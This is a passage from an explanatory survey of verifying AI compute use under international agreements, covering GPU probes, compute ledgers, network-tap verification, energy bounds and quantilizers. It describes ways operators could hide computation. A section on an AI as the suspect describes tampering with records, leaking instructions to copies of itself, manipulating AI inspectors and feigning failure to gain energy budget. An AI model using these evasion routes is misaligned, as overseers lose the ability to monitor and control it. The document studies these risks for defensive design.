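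The same author doubts that such protocols address a real need. They are meant for a treaty that pauses AI development but lets countries keep using approved models. The countries could instead put the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland, for example, and have American and Chinese technicians set up each machine together. If nobody needs the chips, inspectors can check that they are switched off. A memory challenge is worth its complications only where neither side will accept joint control of the machines, and the author thinks researchers should find a concrete case of this kind before working further on the protocols.

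### Probing GPUs that the prover controls

Monfared and colleagues tried several of these ideas on real GPUs, assuming that the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor the computer it is plugged into. They sent the GPU timed tasks and measured how much an AI model running at the same time delayed the answers. Their four probes put pressure on different parts of the chip:

| Probe | Task | What it competes for |
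|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Find a hash below a target with Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory | General-purpose circuits and memory |
| Delay function | Square a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number | General-purpose circuits |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply matrices generated from a seed until the hash of a product is below a target | Tensor cores |
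| Memory test | Hash data that should already be in the GPU's memory | Memory space |

The delay function is useful for timing because each squaring needs the result of the one before, and there is no known shortcut for anyone who doesn't know the factors of the large number. Extra processors therefore don't speed up a single chain, and answer times vary much less than they do for the puzzles, where they depend on luck.

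On a T4, a small data-centre GPU, the hash puzzles took longer when a language model was running, and the delay was greater with a 7-billion-weight model than with a 1.1-billion-weight one. The matrix puzzles, which used 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, showed the same pattern on an H100. The verifier checked the products with five rounds of Freivalds' method, each using a random list of zeros and ones, so a wrong product had at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

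The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues put 60 gigabytes of challenge data in an H100 GPU's memory and sent queries at random moments. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the computer's main memory instead. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion weights on the GPU, part of the challenge data no longer fitted, and they could detect this from the delay.

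The four probes also differed in their overhead. Over ten minutes, the hash puzzles, delay functions and matrix puzzles noticeably raised the GPU's power use, and the hash puzzles and delay functions slowed the language model running beside them. The memory test hardly affected power use or the model's speed, because the GPU had to respond only about once a minute. But it reserved 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, which an honest operator then couldn't use for the declared model. The roughly 20 gigabytes left free were enough for a hidden model with many billions of weights.

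#### How a prover might respond

A prover that expects puzzles can pause its hidden work when one arrives, answer at full speed, and then resume. Occasional puzzles therefore reveal little, and constant ones would leave no capacity for declared work. The memory test is harder to evade because the prover can pause a program instantly but needs time to restore gigabytes of missing data.

A prover may also pass the probe to another GPU. To make this harder, Monfared and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint based on rounding errors, which differ between GPU models. This can expose a substitute of a different model, but not one of the same model. They accept that limitation for their purposes, but it isn't acceptable for compute accounting, because an undeclared GPU of the right model could answer every probe. The verifier would need physical evidence of which chips exist and how they are connected.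 A prover that secretly installed faster chips than it declared could also answer on time with capacity to spare.

Monfared and colleagues describe the probes as indicators rather than proofs and don't claim they would withstand a determined adversary. They set no threshold for an alarm and didn't measure how often the probes would miss hidden work or raise a false alarm about an honest operator. At a site with 10,000 GPUs, each answering one memory query a minute, even a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce ten false alarms every minute.

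## Adding up the accounts for a whole data centre

Compute accounting gives a single figure for the most computation a prover could have hidden from all the checks at a large site. The verifier starts with everything the machines could have computed, then subtracts the declared work it has verified and the time it knows the machines were idle.

The remainder doesn't have to be zero. In the version that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes, a data centre's operator keeps a registry of what the chips did, lets a verifier check it, and then argues that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. The acceptable remainder depends on the rule, since chip-hours that are too few to train a large model may be more than enough to run one.

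### A ledger for 10,000 chips

A data centre with 10,000 A100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. At the published peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second per chip, it could perform about 8.1 × 10^24 operations in that time.

Suppose the prover declares a training run of 2.4 × 10^24 operations and a chatbot service of 4 × 10^23, and the verifier confirms both by re-running samples. Inspectors also confirm that 2,000 chips stayed switched off. These entries take up 30%, 5% and 20% of the capacity, leaving 45%, or 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

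An honest prover could easily end up with a remainder like that, because chips rarely run at their peak. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and that training commonly reaches about 50%. If the training run reached 50% of peak speed and the chatbot 25%, then training took up 60% of the month's chip-time, the chatbot took up 20%, and chips sat idle for the remaining 20%.

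But the verifier doesn't know those speeds, and a prover with better software could finish early and use the time left over. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest counting chip-hours and assuming that the declared work ran efficiently. If the verifier assumes 60% of peak speed for training and 40% for the chatbot, the ledger looks like this:

| Entry | Share of peak operations | Chip-time actually used | Chip-time the verifier credits |
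|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Chatbot | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Chips switched off | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Unexplained | 45% | 0% | 17.5% |

Although this prover hid nothing, 1.26 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for 1.4 × 10^24 operations at peak speed. To avoid false alarms, Baker and colleagues would base the assumed speeds on what provers can achieve in practice, and offer slower provers technical help to reach those speeds.

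Counting chip-hours could also miss hidden computation. While a chip running a chatbot waits for the model's weights to arrive from memory, most of its arithmetic circuits are idle, and a hidden program that needs little data might use them without lengthening the declared job. A verifier who can't rule that out has to use the 45% figure instead.

### What distorts the sum

Training programs often do some of their arithmetic twice. Calculating how each weight should change requires the intermediate values from the forward pass, the run through the network that produces its output. Storing those values takes up memory, so many programs discard them and calculate them again. Baker and colleagues distinguish model operations, which count each calculation once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats. The forward pass is about a third of the arithmetic in a training step, so a program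 that repeats all of it performs four operations for every three the model requires.

In the ledger, the repeats would add 8 × 10^23 operations to the training run, a tenth of the site's capacity. If the verifier allows for them, a prover can claim to have repeated the forward pass but actually store the values and use the spare operations for something else. If the verifier doesn't, honest repeats look like hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of hardware operations to model operations. The strictest cap would forbid repeats altogether and make training considerably less efficient. The problem hardly arises when running a finished model, which doesn't normally involve repeats.

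A prover can also inflate the declared work. It might declare the same job twice under slightly different descriptions, or submit code full of calculations whose results are never used, then skip those calculations. Searching for near-duplicates deals with the repeated jobs. Unused calculations are harder to find, and Baker and colleagues consider them the hardest form of inflation to counter.

A data centre's computing capacity depends on the number format it uses. An A100's peak is 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion in 8-bit, so the same site has a monthly capacity of 5 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^25 operations. A job of 5 × 10^23 operations would fill the month in 32-bit arithmetic but take less than two days in 16-bit. A prover who declared 32-bit but used 16-bit would gain four weeks of undeclared computing time, so an auditor who re-runs samples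 has to check the number format as well as the answer.

#### Readings that fit more than one job

The total can become less accurate when the verifier uses power readings to estimate operations. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. One server's power reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the other's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. A prover that ran 200 operations on each server can declare 100 operations of the other job on each, hiding 200 of its 400 operations. The researchers suggest accepting only declarations close to the maximum work the machines could have done.

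The verifier might instead count the chip-hours whose power pattern matches verified work. This requires recordings of every permitted activity, and some can be left out without any intent to cheat. In the current-probe tests on an H200, Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of a model writing text. It raised alarms whenever the chip was idle or processing a prompt, so inspectors would have noticed a problem. When he also used recordings of the idle chip to set the alarm threshold, but did not train the detector on them, it missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on the declared work.

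#### Machines missing from the ledger

These errors all concern machines the verifier knows about, but a thousand unregistered A100s would add 8 × 10^23 operations a month without changing any entry in the accounts. An agreement must also specify which chips count, and *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could be used for violations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, whereas a prover could spread a training run over many small sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. How quickly a chip answers servers in known places could also show roughly where it is, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Baker and colleagues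 propose that inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators at the registered sites.

### What the energy bounds would allow

The energy measurements on single A100s gave upper bounds on hidden work of 0.059, 0.34 and 1.16 of a chip's capacity, depending on what else the verifier knew. Multiplied by the site's capacity, they come to:

| Hidden share | Hidden operations in 30 days | Same work at the site's full 16-bit speed | Time to accumulate 10^26 operations |
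|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1.8 days | 17 years |
| 0.34 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 10 days | 3 years |
| 1.16 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 35 days | 11 months |

Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the smallest share, 4.8 × 10^23 operations, would in principle be enough to train a model with 40 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. This share is well below the 10^26 operations that Kimpson and colleagues mention as the size above which a US executive order temporarily required developers to report a model. The largest share exceeds a full month's work because it allows for hidden 8-bit arithmetic.

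The table is only an illustration, because nobody has derived a bound for a whole facility. It assumes that every chip behaves like the few the researchers tested and has its own trusted meter. Shared meters would leave the prover more room for undeclared computation.

### One request in MIRI's system

Energy use reveals little about which program ran. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes instead recording what passes between the machines and the outside world. It is a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper assumes an agreement between rival states. The prover may be a government working with all of its companies, and the verifier may be trying to steal the prover's models.

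A customer's question to a chatbot would pass through the system as follows:

1. The question reaches a group of servers through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies everything on the cable, hashes the traffic in batches and sends out only the hashes. It doesn't know which batch holds the question.
2. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the verifier's tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
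3. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated evaluation environment inside the prover's data centre.
4. The prover supplies the original traffic and the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the weights, the type of chip, the software versions and the batch size.
5. Computers in the evaluation environment check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the question and answer, and run the model again.
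6. They check whether the agreement permits that model and that use of it.
7. They compare verdicts, and if they agree, a short result in a format settled beforehand goes to both sides.

If the prover can't produce traffic that matches the hashes, it fails the challenge outright. An answer that doesn't reproduce is investigated, since the cause could be a fault. If the computers produce different results, no result leaves, and the discrepancy has to be investigated.

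#### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

The evaluation environment contains at least three small clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Even in the verifier's own cluster, the fast GPU machine is untrusted. A very simple computer, which engineers can examine thoroughly, sends it the question but withholds the answer that the prover reported. This prevents a compromised GPU machine from simply copying that answer.

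The two sides jointly inspect only simple optical parts. A fibre splitter, for instance, can be two strands of glass fused together, and a microscope is enough to check for tampering. Chips are far harder to inspect. The working paper cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuitry or changing the layout.

#### What doesn't cross the cable

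A tap can't detect a computation whose results stay inside the building or leave by another route, such as radio waves or the power line. The working paper proposes filters, enclosures and jamming to keep leaks by these other routes below a few kilobits per second, rather than stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years to leak, but about 10 megabytes of text could leak each day.

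The taps also sit on the cables that carry questions and answers, not on the much faster ones between servers. This placement suits a chatbot that runs on a few hundred chips. But for a large training run, either the operator would have to put the entire cluster behind the taps, or the verifier would need taps that can sample the faster cables.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Nobody has built the complete system. According to the working paper, its parts are at very different stages:

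| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Devices that copy and record network traffic | On sale, and in use at stock exchanges and telephone companies |
| A filter for messages hidden in packet headers and timing | Working prototype on a programmable switch; no version in fixed circuits |
| Exact replay of a GPU's rounding in software | Proof of concept on a model with 4 billion weights |
| AI inspectors that judge what a workload was for | Demonstration that told training from inference using chip telemetry |
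| Evaluation environment with rival clusters | Design, with simpler precedents in nuclear warhead inspection |
| Timed probe that tells one server's memory from another's | Nobody has demonstrated it |
| Simulation that compares the machines' capacity with their output | Idea awaiting unpublished work by others |

The last row is the compute accounting. Without it, the system can check the traffic it sampled but can't determine how much of the machines' time that traffic accounts for.

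Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed design for the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would hash everything entering and leaving a cluster and remove hidden signals from the traffic. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. An earlier edition, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), excludes undeclared machines entirely, so the ledger would still need an inventory from another source.

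One supporting technique already tested in the laboratory is regular memory wipes, which would stop a hidden job from building up results over weeks. After first experiments on H200s, samdorey estimates in *Memory Wipes* that a complete wipe of a GB200, a newer NVIDIA system, would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write. A site that did this every week would lose a seventh of its capacity. Leaving out the disks cuts the time to about 43 minutes, so disks would probably have to stay outside the monitored servers.

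### Whom each design has to trust

The 2026 system is a response to proposals that put more trust in hardware or in people. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about the work and, if the parties wish, block work that breaks a rule. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the keys used to sign those statements.

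Baker and colleagues would spread verification across six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies more on access for inspectors, who can often do the job in person where the technology isn't ready. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the cables between groups of, say, 128 chips, which leaves enough capacity for text but too little for training across groups.

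| Proposal | What it must trust | Readiness | How it protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Depends on the layer: the chips, secured sensors and clusters, or staff who are willing to talk | Whistleblowing and interviews need little preparation; a cheat could probably evade the technical layers for now | Analyses data in secured clusters; limits what staff may disclose |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | The chip inventory, and a data centre that both sides accept | Inspections could begin at once; most other methods need years of research | Re-runs work in the shared data centre; cable limits reveal no code |
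| Petrie and colleagues | The enclosure, the guarantee processor and their supply chain | Early versions may compromise on security | Encrypts data and releases only broad claims, such as a limit on training operations |
| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | Physical guards and simple optical parts; each side trusts only its own chips | Some parts exist; the whole is a design | Keeps all data on site and releases only hashes and agreed verdicts |

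The guarantee processor would be the best device for this accounting, since it could monitor every job on its chip and add up the results across a site. But the accounts would then depend entirely on an enclosure that has to withstand attacks by a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The 2026 working paper advises against this route, noting that nuclear inspectors spent three decades trying to develop electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

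Commercial chips already have some of the features that Petrie and colleagues want. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that chips can prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have current security updates, and that a protected area inside a GPU can show which code it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that NVIDIA's version on the H100 is better suited to checking a single GPU than to verifying a full training run. An operator could use it to support individual ledger entries if the verifier trusts NVIDIA.

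### When the suspect is the AI

These proposals mostly concern operators and governments that might cheat. Some of the difficulties disappear if the untrusted party is instead the AI running on the machines, and the operator wants to know what it is doing. The operator can supply a complete inventory, meter every chip and lock the clock speeds, which would remove the main obstacle to the lower energy bounds. It also has little reason to hide the AI's weights from its own auditors, so it could omit most of the measures for protecting secrets.

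The records become less reliable, though, because an AI that writes or administers the site's software might alter the manifest, delete stored traffic or tamper with the program that replays it. The taps still commit to whatever crossed the cable, as long as the AI can't reach the taps, the evaluation environment or the list of chips. Unregistered machines also remain a problem, because an AI might rent or break into machines it doesn't own.

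Whistleblowers and interviews, the easiest layers to put in place, would probably help less. Baker and colleagues rely on large AI projects having hundreds of employees, some of whom would know about a violation or notice a false declaration. An AI might need no human accomplices, although staff could still report anything odd they saw.

A leak of one kilobit per second is also more serious here. It is almost useless for stealing a large model, but it carries about 10 megabytes a day, which is enough to send instructions to a copy of the AI elsewhere. The AI may not even need the leak, because it could send the instructions in the chatbot's answers, which are allowed to leave through the tapped cable.

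Checking the records later may not be enough either. The 2026 working paper relies on fear of exposure to deter cheating, which may not work on an AI that needs to get only one harmful answer out. The operator could hold answers back until the evaluation environment has checked them, but the environment would then have to check every answer instead of a sample, and customers would have to wait.

The working paper also proposes using AI inspectors to judge what each workload was for, and acknowledges that text in the records might be written to manipulate them. A government would have to work out how to fool an inspector, but a suspect AI might already know, particularly if the inspector is a copy of the same model.

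## Whether an energy limit restricts what the AI can work out

The LessWrong developer who argued that a meter could reveal an AI's purposes treated planning as a search. If one possible plan in 2^40 achieves the stated goal, the AI has to try about 2^40 plans, or a trillion, to find one. If the AI also wants the plan to look innocent and serve a hidden goal, and only one in 2^20 (about a million) of the plans that achieve the stated goal does both, the search takes about 2^60 trials. The developer argued that auditors can tell which of the two searches a machine performed, and that inventing an innocent explanation for the longer one would take still more computation.

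### What the two searches would use

If each trial took one picojoule, about what an A100 uses for one 16-bit operation, the honest search would use 1.1 joules and the deceptive one 1.15 million joules, about a third of a kilowatt-hour. A 700-watt chip uses 1.1 joules in under two milliseconds and 1.15 million joules in 27 minutes.

Whether a meter can distinguish the searches depends on how long the machine runs and what else it does. The uncertainty in the A100's overhead power was 41.2 watts, which adds up to 1.15 million joules in just under eight hours. An AI that spread the deceptive search over a working day on one chip could hide it within that uncertainty. Across 10,000 chips, the same amount accumulates in about three seconds. The meter works best in the version of the scheme that gives the AI a small energy budget for a single question.

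Testing a plan normally takes far more than one operation, however:

| What one trial involves | Energy per trial | 2^40 trials | 2^60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 1 picojoule | 1.1 joules | 0.32 kWh |
| A language model with 7 billion weights reads a plan of 1,000 tokens | 14 joules | 4.3 million kWh | 4.5 trillion kWh |
| One GPU runs a program for five hours | 3.5 kWh | 3.8 trillion kWh | 4 × 10^18 kWh |

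The second row assumes one picojoule per operation, and the third assumes a 700-watt GPU. The five-hour figure comes from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), in which an AI system repeatedly rewrote a mathematical search program and ran each new version for about that long.

When each trial uses this much energy, a meter could easily tell the two searches apart. It could also detect a single extra five-hour trial on a chip that was supposed to be idle. But 3.8 trillion kilowatt-hours is close to what the United States uses in a year, so nobody could carry out even the honest search in the last row. An AI that solves such problems can't be trying plans blindly, so the developer's argument, which depends on blind search, doesn't apply to it.

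If the search were blind, the energy meter wouldn't need to be precise. A prover that secretly doubled the number of trials could find two good plans instead of one and choose the one it preferred, gaining one bit of selection. To gain the 20 bits in the example, it would have to hide a million times the declared work. An AI limited to 2^40 trials would still find a deceptive plan by chance about once in a million searches.

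### What the argument assumes

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- A failed trial tells the AI nothing about which plan to try next.
- The auditor knows the least energy that a trial can use.
- A plan that achieves the stated goal is no more likely than any other to serve the hidden one.
- The AI has no useful results left over from earlier work.

Bitcoin's designers built its puzzle to behave this way, using unpredictable hashes and fresh data each time. Requiring 60 leading zeros instead of 40 multiplies the work by 2^20, as in the developer's example. The developer said that the difficulty of a search also depends on the problem's structure, but set this aside for simplicity.

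Most planning problems have structure that a search can exploit. A lock with 40 switches can take 2^40 trials to open if it gives no sign until every switch is right. If each switch clicks when it reaches the right position, 40 trials are enough. Adding 20 hidden switches raises the work from 40 trials to 60 for the clicking lock, but multiplies it by about a million for the silent one.

Route planning is a more realistic case. A driver who has to visit 20 towns and return home can choose among about 6 × 10^16 (roughly 2^56) round trips. A method from the early 1960s finds the shortest one in a few hundred million steps by first working out the best ways to cover smaller groups of towns. A driver who secretly wanted to visit one particular town immediately after another could add that condition to the same calculation with almost no extra computation.

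An AI may also be able to find an honest solution first and then alter it. For example, if asked for a program that accepts files from strangers, it can write a sound one and then create a security hole by deleting the line that checks a file's length. This edit adds very little work to the honest search, so the meter has almost nothing to detect.

The stated and hidden goals may also overlap. A plan to cure a disease might require a lot of money and computing power, which would be useful to an AI with almost any other aim. If one good plan in eight also served the hidden goal, finding one would take only eight times as many trials, or 2^43.

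### When a supposed minimum turns out to be too high

To calculate the maximum number of trials from a meter reading, the auditor needs to know the least work a trial can take. Usually the auditor knows only the best published method, and someone may find one that takes less work.

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that reduces this to 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests score the results. The system found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reports that later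 work extended the result to ordinary numbers.

The method saves one multiplication in 49, and the saving compounds when a program applies it to blocks within blocks. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, it needs about 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The first version for ordinary numbers needed so many additions that it would have used fewer total operations than Strassen's only for matrices with at least around 10^17 rows, based on the leading terms of the two operation-count formulas. Dumas and colleagues reduced the additions and other minor operations in each 4 × 4 step from 315 to 204. Their most efficient variant starts to use fewer operations than a comparable version of Strassen's method at around 4,500 rows.

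These savings are far too small to close a gap of 2^20, but they show that an auditor can't assume an amount of computation is the minimum just because nobody has improved on it for half a century. For the 10,000-row matrices, an auditor who assumed this about the ordinary method would, in principle, overestimate the minimum by more than a factor of two.

AlphaEvolve also shows that running fewer trials doesn't necessarily use less energy. Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of samples from a language model were enough, while FunSearch, the system's predecessor, used millions. A thousandfold reduction saves about ten bits, half of the gap in the developer's example. But each FunSearch test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve could use around 100 hours of computing per candidate. At those limits, a million FunSearch tests would take about 330,000 hours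 and a thousand AlphaEvolve tests would take 100,000. AlphaEvolve's tests can also run on more powerful chips, which may use more energy per hour, so the total energy may not have fallen at all.

Better hardware can also lower the minimum. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that operations per joule can still improve about a hundredfold with the present kind of chip, and about a millionfold with chips that approach Landauer's limit. A millionfold is about 2^20, so a chip that efficient could carry out the deceptive search with the energy a present chip uses for the honest one. Unknown algorithms are the more pressing concern, because nobody can build such a chip yet and an auditor who had inspected the machines would know what chips were in them.

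### Searches that finished before the audit began

Even a perfect meter misses work that the prover did before the meter was switched on. In 1980 Martin Hellman showed how much later work such preparation can save, even when inverting a one-way function. If the function has 2^60 possible inputs, an attacker can spend about 2^60 trials once and store a table of about 2^40 entries, or around 16 terabytes. After that, finding an input that gives a particular output usually takes only about 2^40 trials. The auditor would measure no more energy for each of these searches than for the honest search in the developer's example.

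Proof of work uses fresh random data to change the function each time, so no one can do the work in advance. An auditor can't get the same protection for a question about curing a disease, because the AI may have studied the disease beforehand.

Training is preparation on a huge scale. A language model with 7 billion weights performs about 1.4 × 10^13 (around 2^44) operations to write 1,000 tokens. Training it on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 (around 2^76). An auditor who metered only the answer would measure about one six-billionth of the total computation. Training can give a model general methods that shorten many later searches, even though it isn't a search for one particular deceptive plan. It could also give the model a hidden aim and practice at pursuing it.

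Even if the auditor also metered the training, 2^60 operations would be too few to detect, because they are only about 0.0014% of that training run, which is less than the uncertainty of the reading. Replaying parts of the training can confirm how the developer trained the model, but not which problems it can now solve with little computation.

### Small budgets and feigned failure

One reader in the *Superintelligence* group liked the idea of an energy limit but wasn't convinced that an AI would need much energy to threaten humanity. The human brain, for comparison, uses about 20 watts, so 1.15 million joules would power one for 16 hours, which is long enough for a person to plan a serious fraud. A computer may need much more energy than a brain to do the same thinking, but the limit also has to be high enough for the AI to answer useful questions. An energy limit protects people only if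 harmful answers take more work than useful ones, and for tasks such as programming the difference may be tiny.

The same reader worried that an AI could pretend to fail on hard questions to get a larger energy budget, then use the surplus for its own purposes. The commenter who proposed the scheme answered that even a failed run must leave a trace. This requirement works against an AI that stops early and invents the rest of the trace, or that uses the budget on something it leaves out of the trace, provided the audit can detect large omissions.

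A trace doesn't expose an AI that deliberately chooses a poor method and follows it faithfully. If asked for the shortest route through 20 towns, the AI could test one route after another until the energy ran out. Every step in the trace would be correct. The auditors would realize the AI had chosen a poor method only if they knew the one that solves the problem in a few hundred million steps.

Auditors could make feigned failure less rewarding. They could plant questions whose difficulty they already know, like the "ringers" used in distributed computing, and investigate an AI that fails them. That helps only if the AI can't recognise the planted questions. They could also raise the budget in small steps. If the AI is searching blindly, each doubling of the budget gives it one more bit of selection, so it would have to fail 20 times in a row to get from 2^40 trials to 2^60. An AI with a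 better method might need only one increase, or none.

### Limiting the choice instead of the energy

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more direct restriction, the "quantilizer", in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as plans weighted by how likely a person is to carry them out. It ranks the plans by their expected success at the goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*.

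Suppose people are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the plan with the highest score would cause a disaster that isn't reflected in its score. A person would choose that plan one time in 1,000, and an AI that always takes the highest score would choose it every time. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% picks at random from the top ten plans, so it would choose that plan one time in ten.

No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm therefore can't exceed 1/*q* times the expected harm under the base distribution, even if nobody can say in advance what the harm would be. This factor is 10 when *q* is 10% and 100 when *q* is 1%. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves the stated goal better on average.

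A true limit on blind search would give a similar guarantee. If an AI draws *N* plans from the base distribution and picks one, it can pick a disastrous plan only if one is among the *N* draws, so disaster is at most *N* times as likely as with a single draw. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* describes taking the best of *N* samples as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. The developer's energy budget can be seen as an attempt to limit *N* from outside the machine.

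The quantilizer's advantage is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI ranks the plans. A faster algorithm, a better chip or years of training may improve the ranking, but the final choice is still random within the top fraction. The guarantee doesn't need the assumptions about blind search, energy per trial and stored results, or the assumption that the stated and hidden goals are independent.

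It instead assumes that the AI really chooses at random from the agreed distribution, and that ordinary plans are safe enough for 1/*q* times their expected harm to be acceptable. These requirements are restrictive. In the developer's own example, only one plan in 2^40 achieves the goal, so a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will almost never find it. Setting *q* to 2^−40 would let it find the plan, but would allow a trillion times the expected harm of the base distribution. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to tasks that a person might accomplish on a good day than to problems nobody has come close to solving.

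MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an AI makes 20 decisions in a row and picks each time from the better half of the options, the risk of each decision at most doubles, but a harmful sequence of all 20 can become 2^20 times as likely. A language model that applied the rule separately to every token would exceed that factor within a sentence or two.

Choosing the base distribution is also difficult. Developers commonly train language models with rewards while penalising them for departing too far from a base model that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that this restraint becomes unreliable for an advanced AI when the base model is a learned prediction of what a trusted person would do. Such a model can't completely rule out behaviour that the person would never choose,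 and the AI can exploit this. Cohen and colleagues wrote that present systems were too weak to show exactly this failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that it could matter in practice. Taylor's penalty is different, but it also depends on a base distribution that people can trust.

*Quantilization*, a LessWrong reference page, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build, and a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter called training a quantilizer an open problem. The version that takes the best of *N* samples would be easier to build, and an execution trace could help enforce it. The prover would commit to the base model, the scoring program and the random seed before seeing the question. The verifier would then re-run part of the work to check that the prover drew *N* answers and returned the highest-scoring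 one. The trace would show the number of trials, so nobody would have to estimate it from energy use. But if training has given the base model a hidden aim, even a single random answer may be dangerous.

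## What a verified trace reveals when the AI is more capable than its auditors

An auditor can recalculate a matrix multiplication as easily in a highly capable network as in a weak one, but finding out what the multiplication is for is much harder. In the original LessWrong exchange, a reader doubted that anyone would learn much by auditing the computation in an ordinary human brain, and expected even less from auditing a superhuman AI. The reader accepted that an audit might show that nobody had corrupted the system, but thought corruption was far from the biggest concern.

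The developer called this intuition sensible but wrong. Auditors have full access to an AI's inner workings, which nobody has to a brain. They can also design its internal structures to stay understandable. And they can use simple auditing tools, which the AI can't persuade because they have no general intelligence.

### Full access to a small chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much an investigator can learn from full access to a system. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. They could record every transistor at every moment and remove any of them. Standard neuroscience methods revealed plenty of structure in the data but did not adequately explain how the chip processes information. For example, removing certain transistors stopped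 Donkey Kong and left the other games running. Each of these transistors performs only a tiny, general-purpose operation, so it would be a mistake to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that they were responsible for Donkey Kong.

Engineers do understand the 6502, because people designed it from parts with known purposes. That supports the developer's point about intelligible design, but present AI systems aren't built that way. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. He writes that researchers can gain insight into small mechanisms inside such a system, but no description people can fully understand captures what the whole system does.

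The developer's own plan had a similar problem. One suggestion was an evolutionary search that would alter and recombine typed program fragments. Type checking would ensure that the fragments fit together, but it wouldn't show why the surviving program worked.

A simple program can check execution by comparing hashes and repeating multiplications. This takes no judgment, so the AI can't influence the result by putting persuasive content in the trace. Whether such a program can also check for harm depends on how precisely someone can define harm.

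### Claims that a weak verifier can check

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several other computer scientists, proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check the answers of a prover with unlimited power. This works for any question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. For example, the verifier can check whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game with a limited number of moves. The verifier doesn't have to play well, and a more capable prover has no better chance of fooling it.

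This works because the rules define a win exactly, so the protocol can turn them into equations. The proof systems for neural networks do the same with the rules of arithmetic. Other claims about an AI are harder to put in that form:

| Claim | What a weak verifier can do |
|---|---|
| This output came from these weights and this input | Check a succinct proof, or referee a dispute between two provers |
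| This program never writes outside its own memory | Check a formal proof, if the prover can supply one |
| This network never approves an applicant whose debt exceeds their income | Check a proof for a small network; for a large one, usually nobody can produce the proof |
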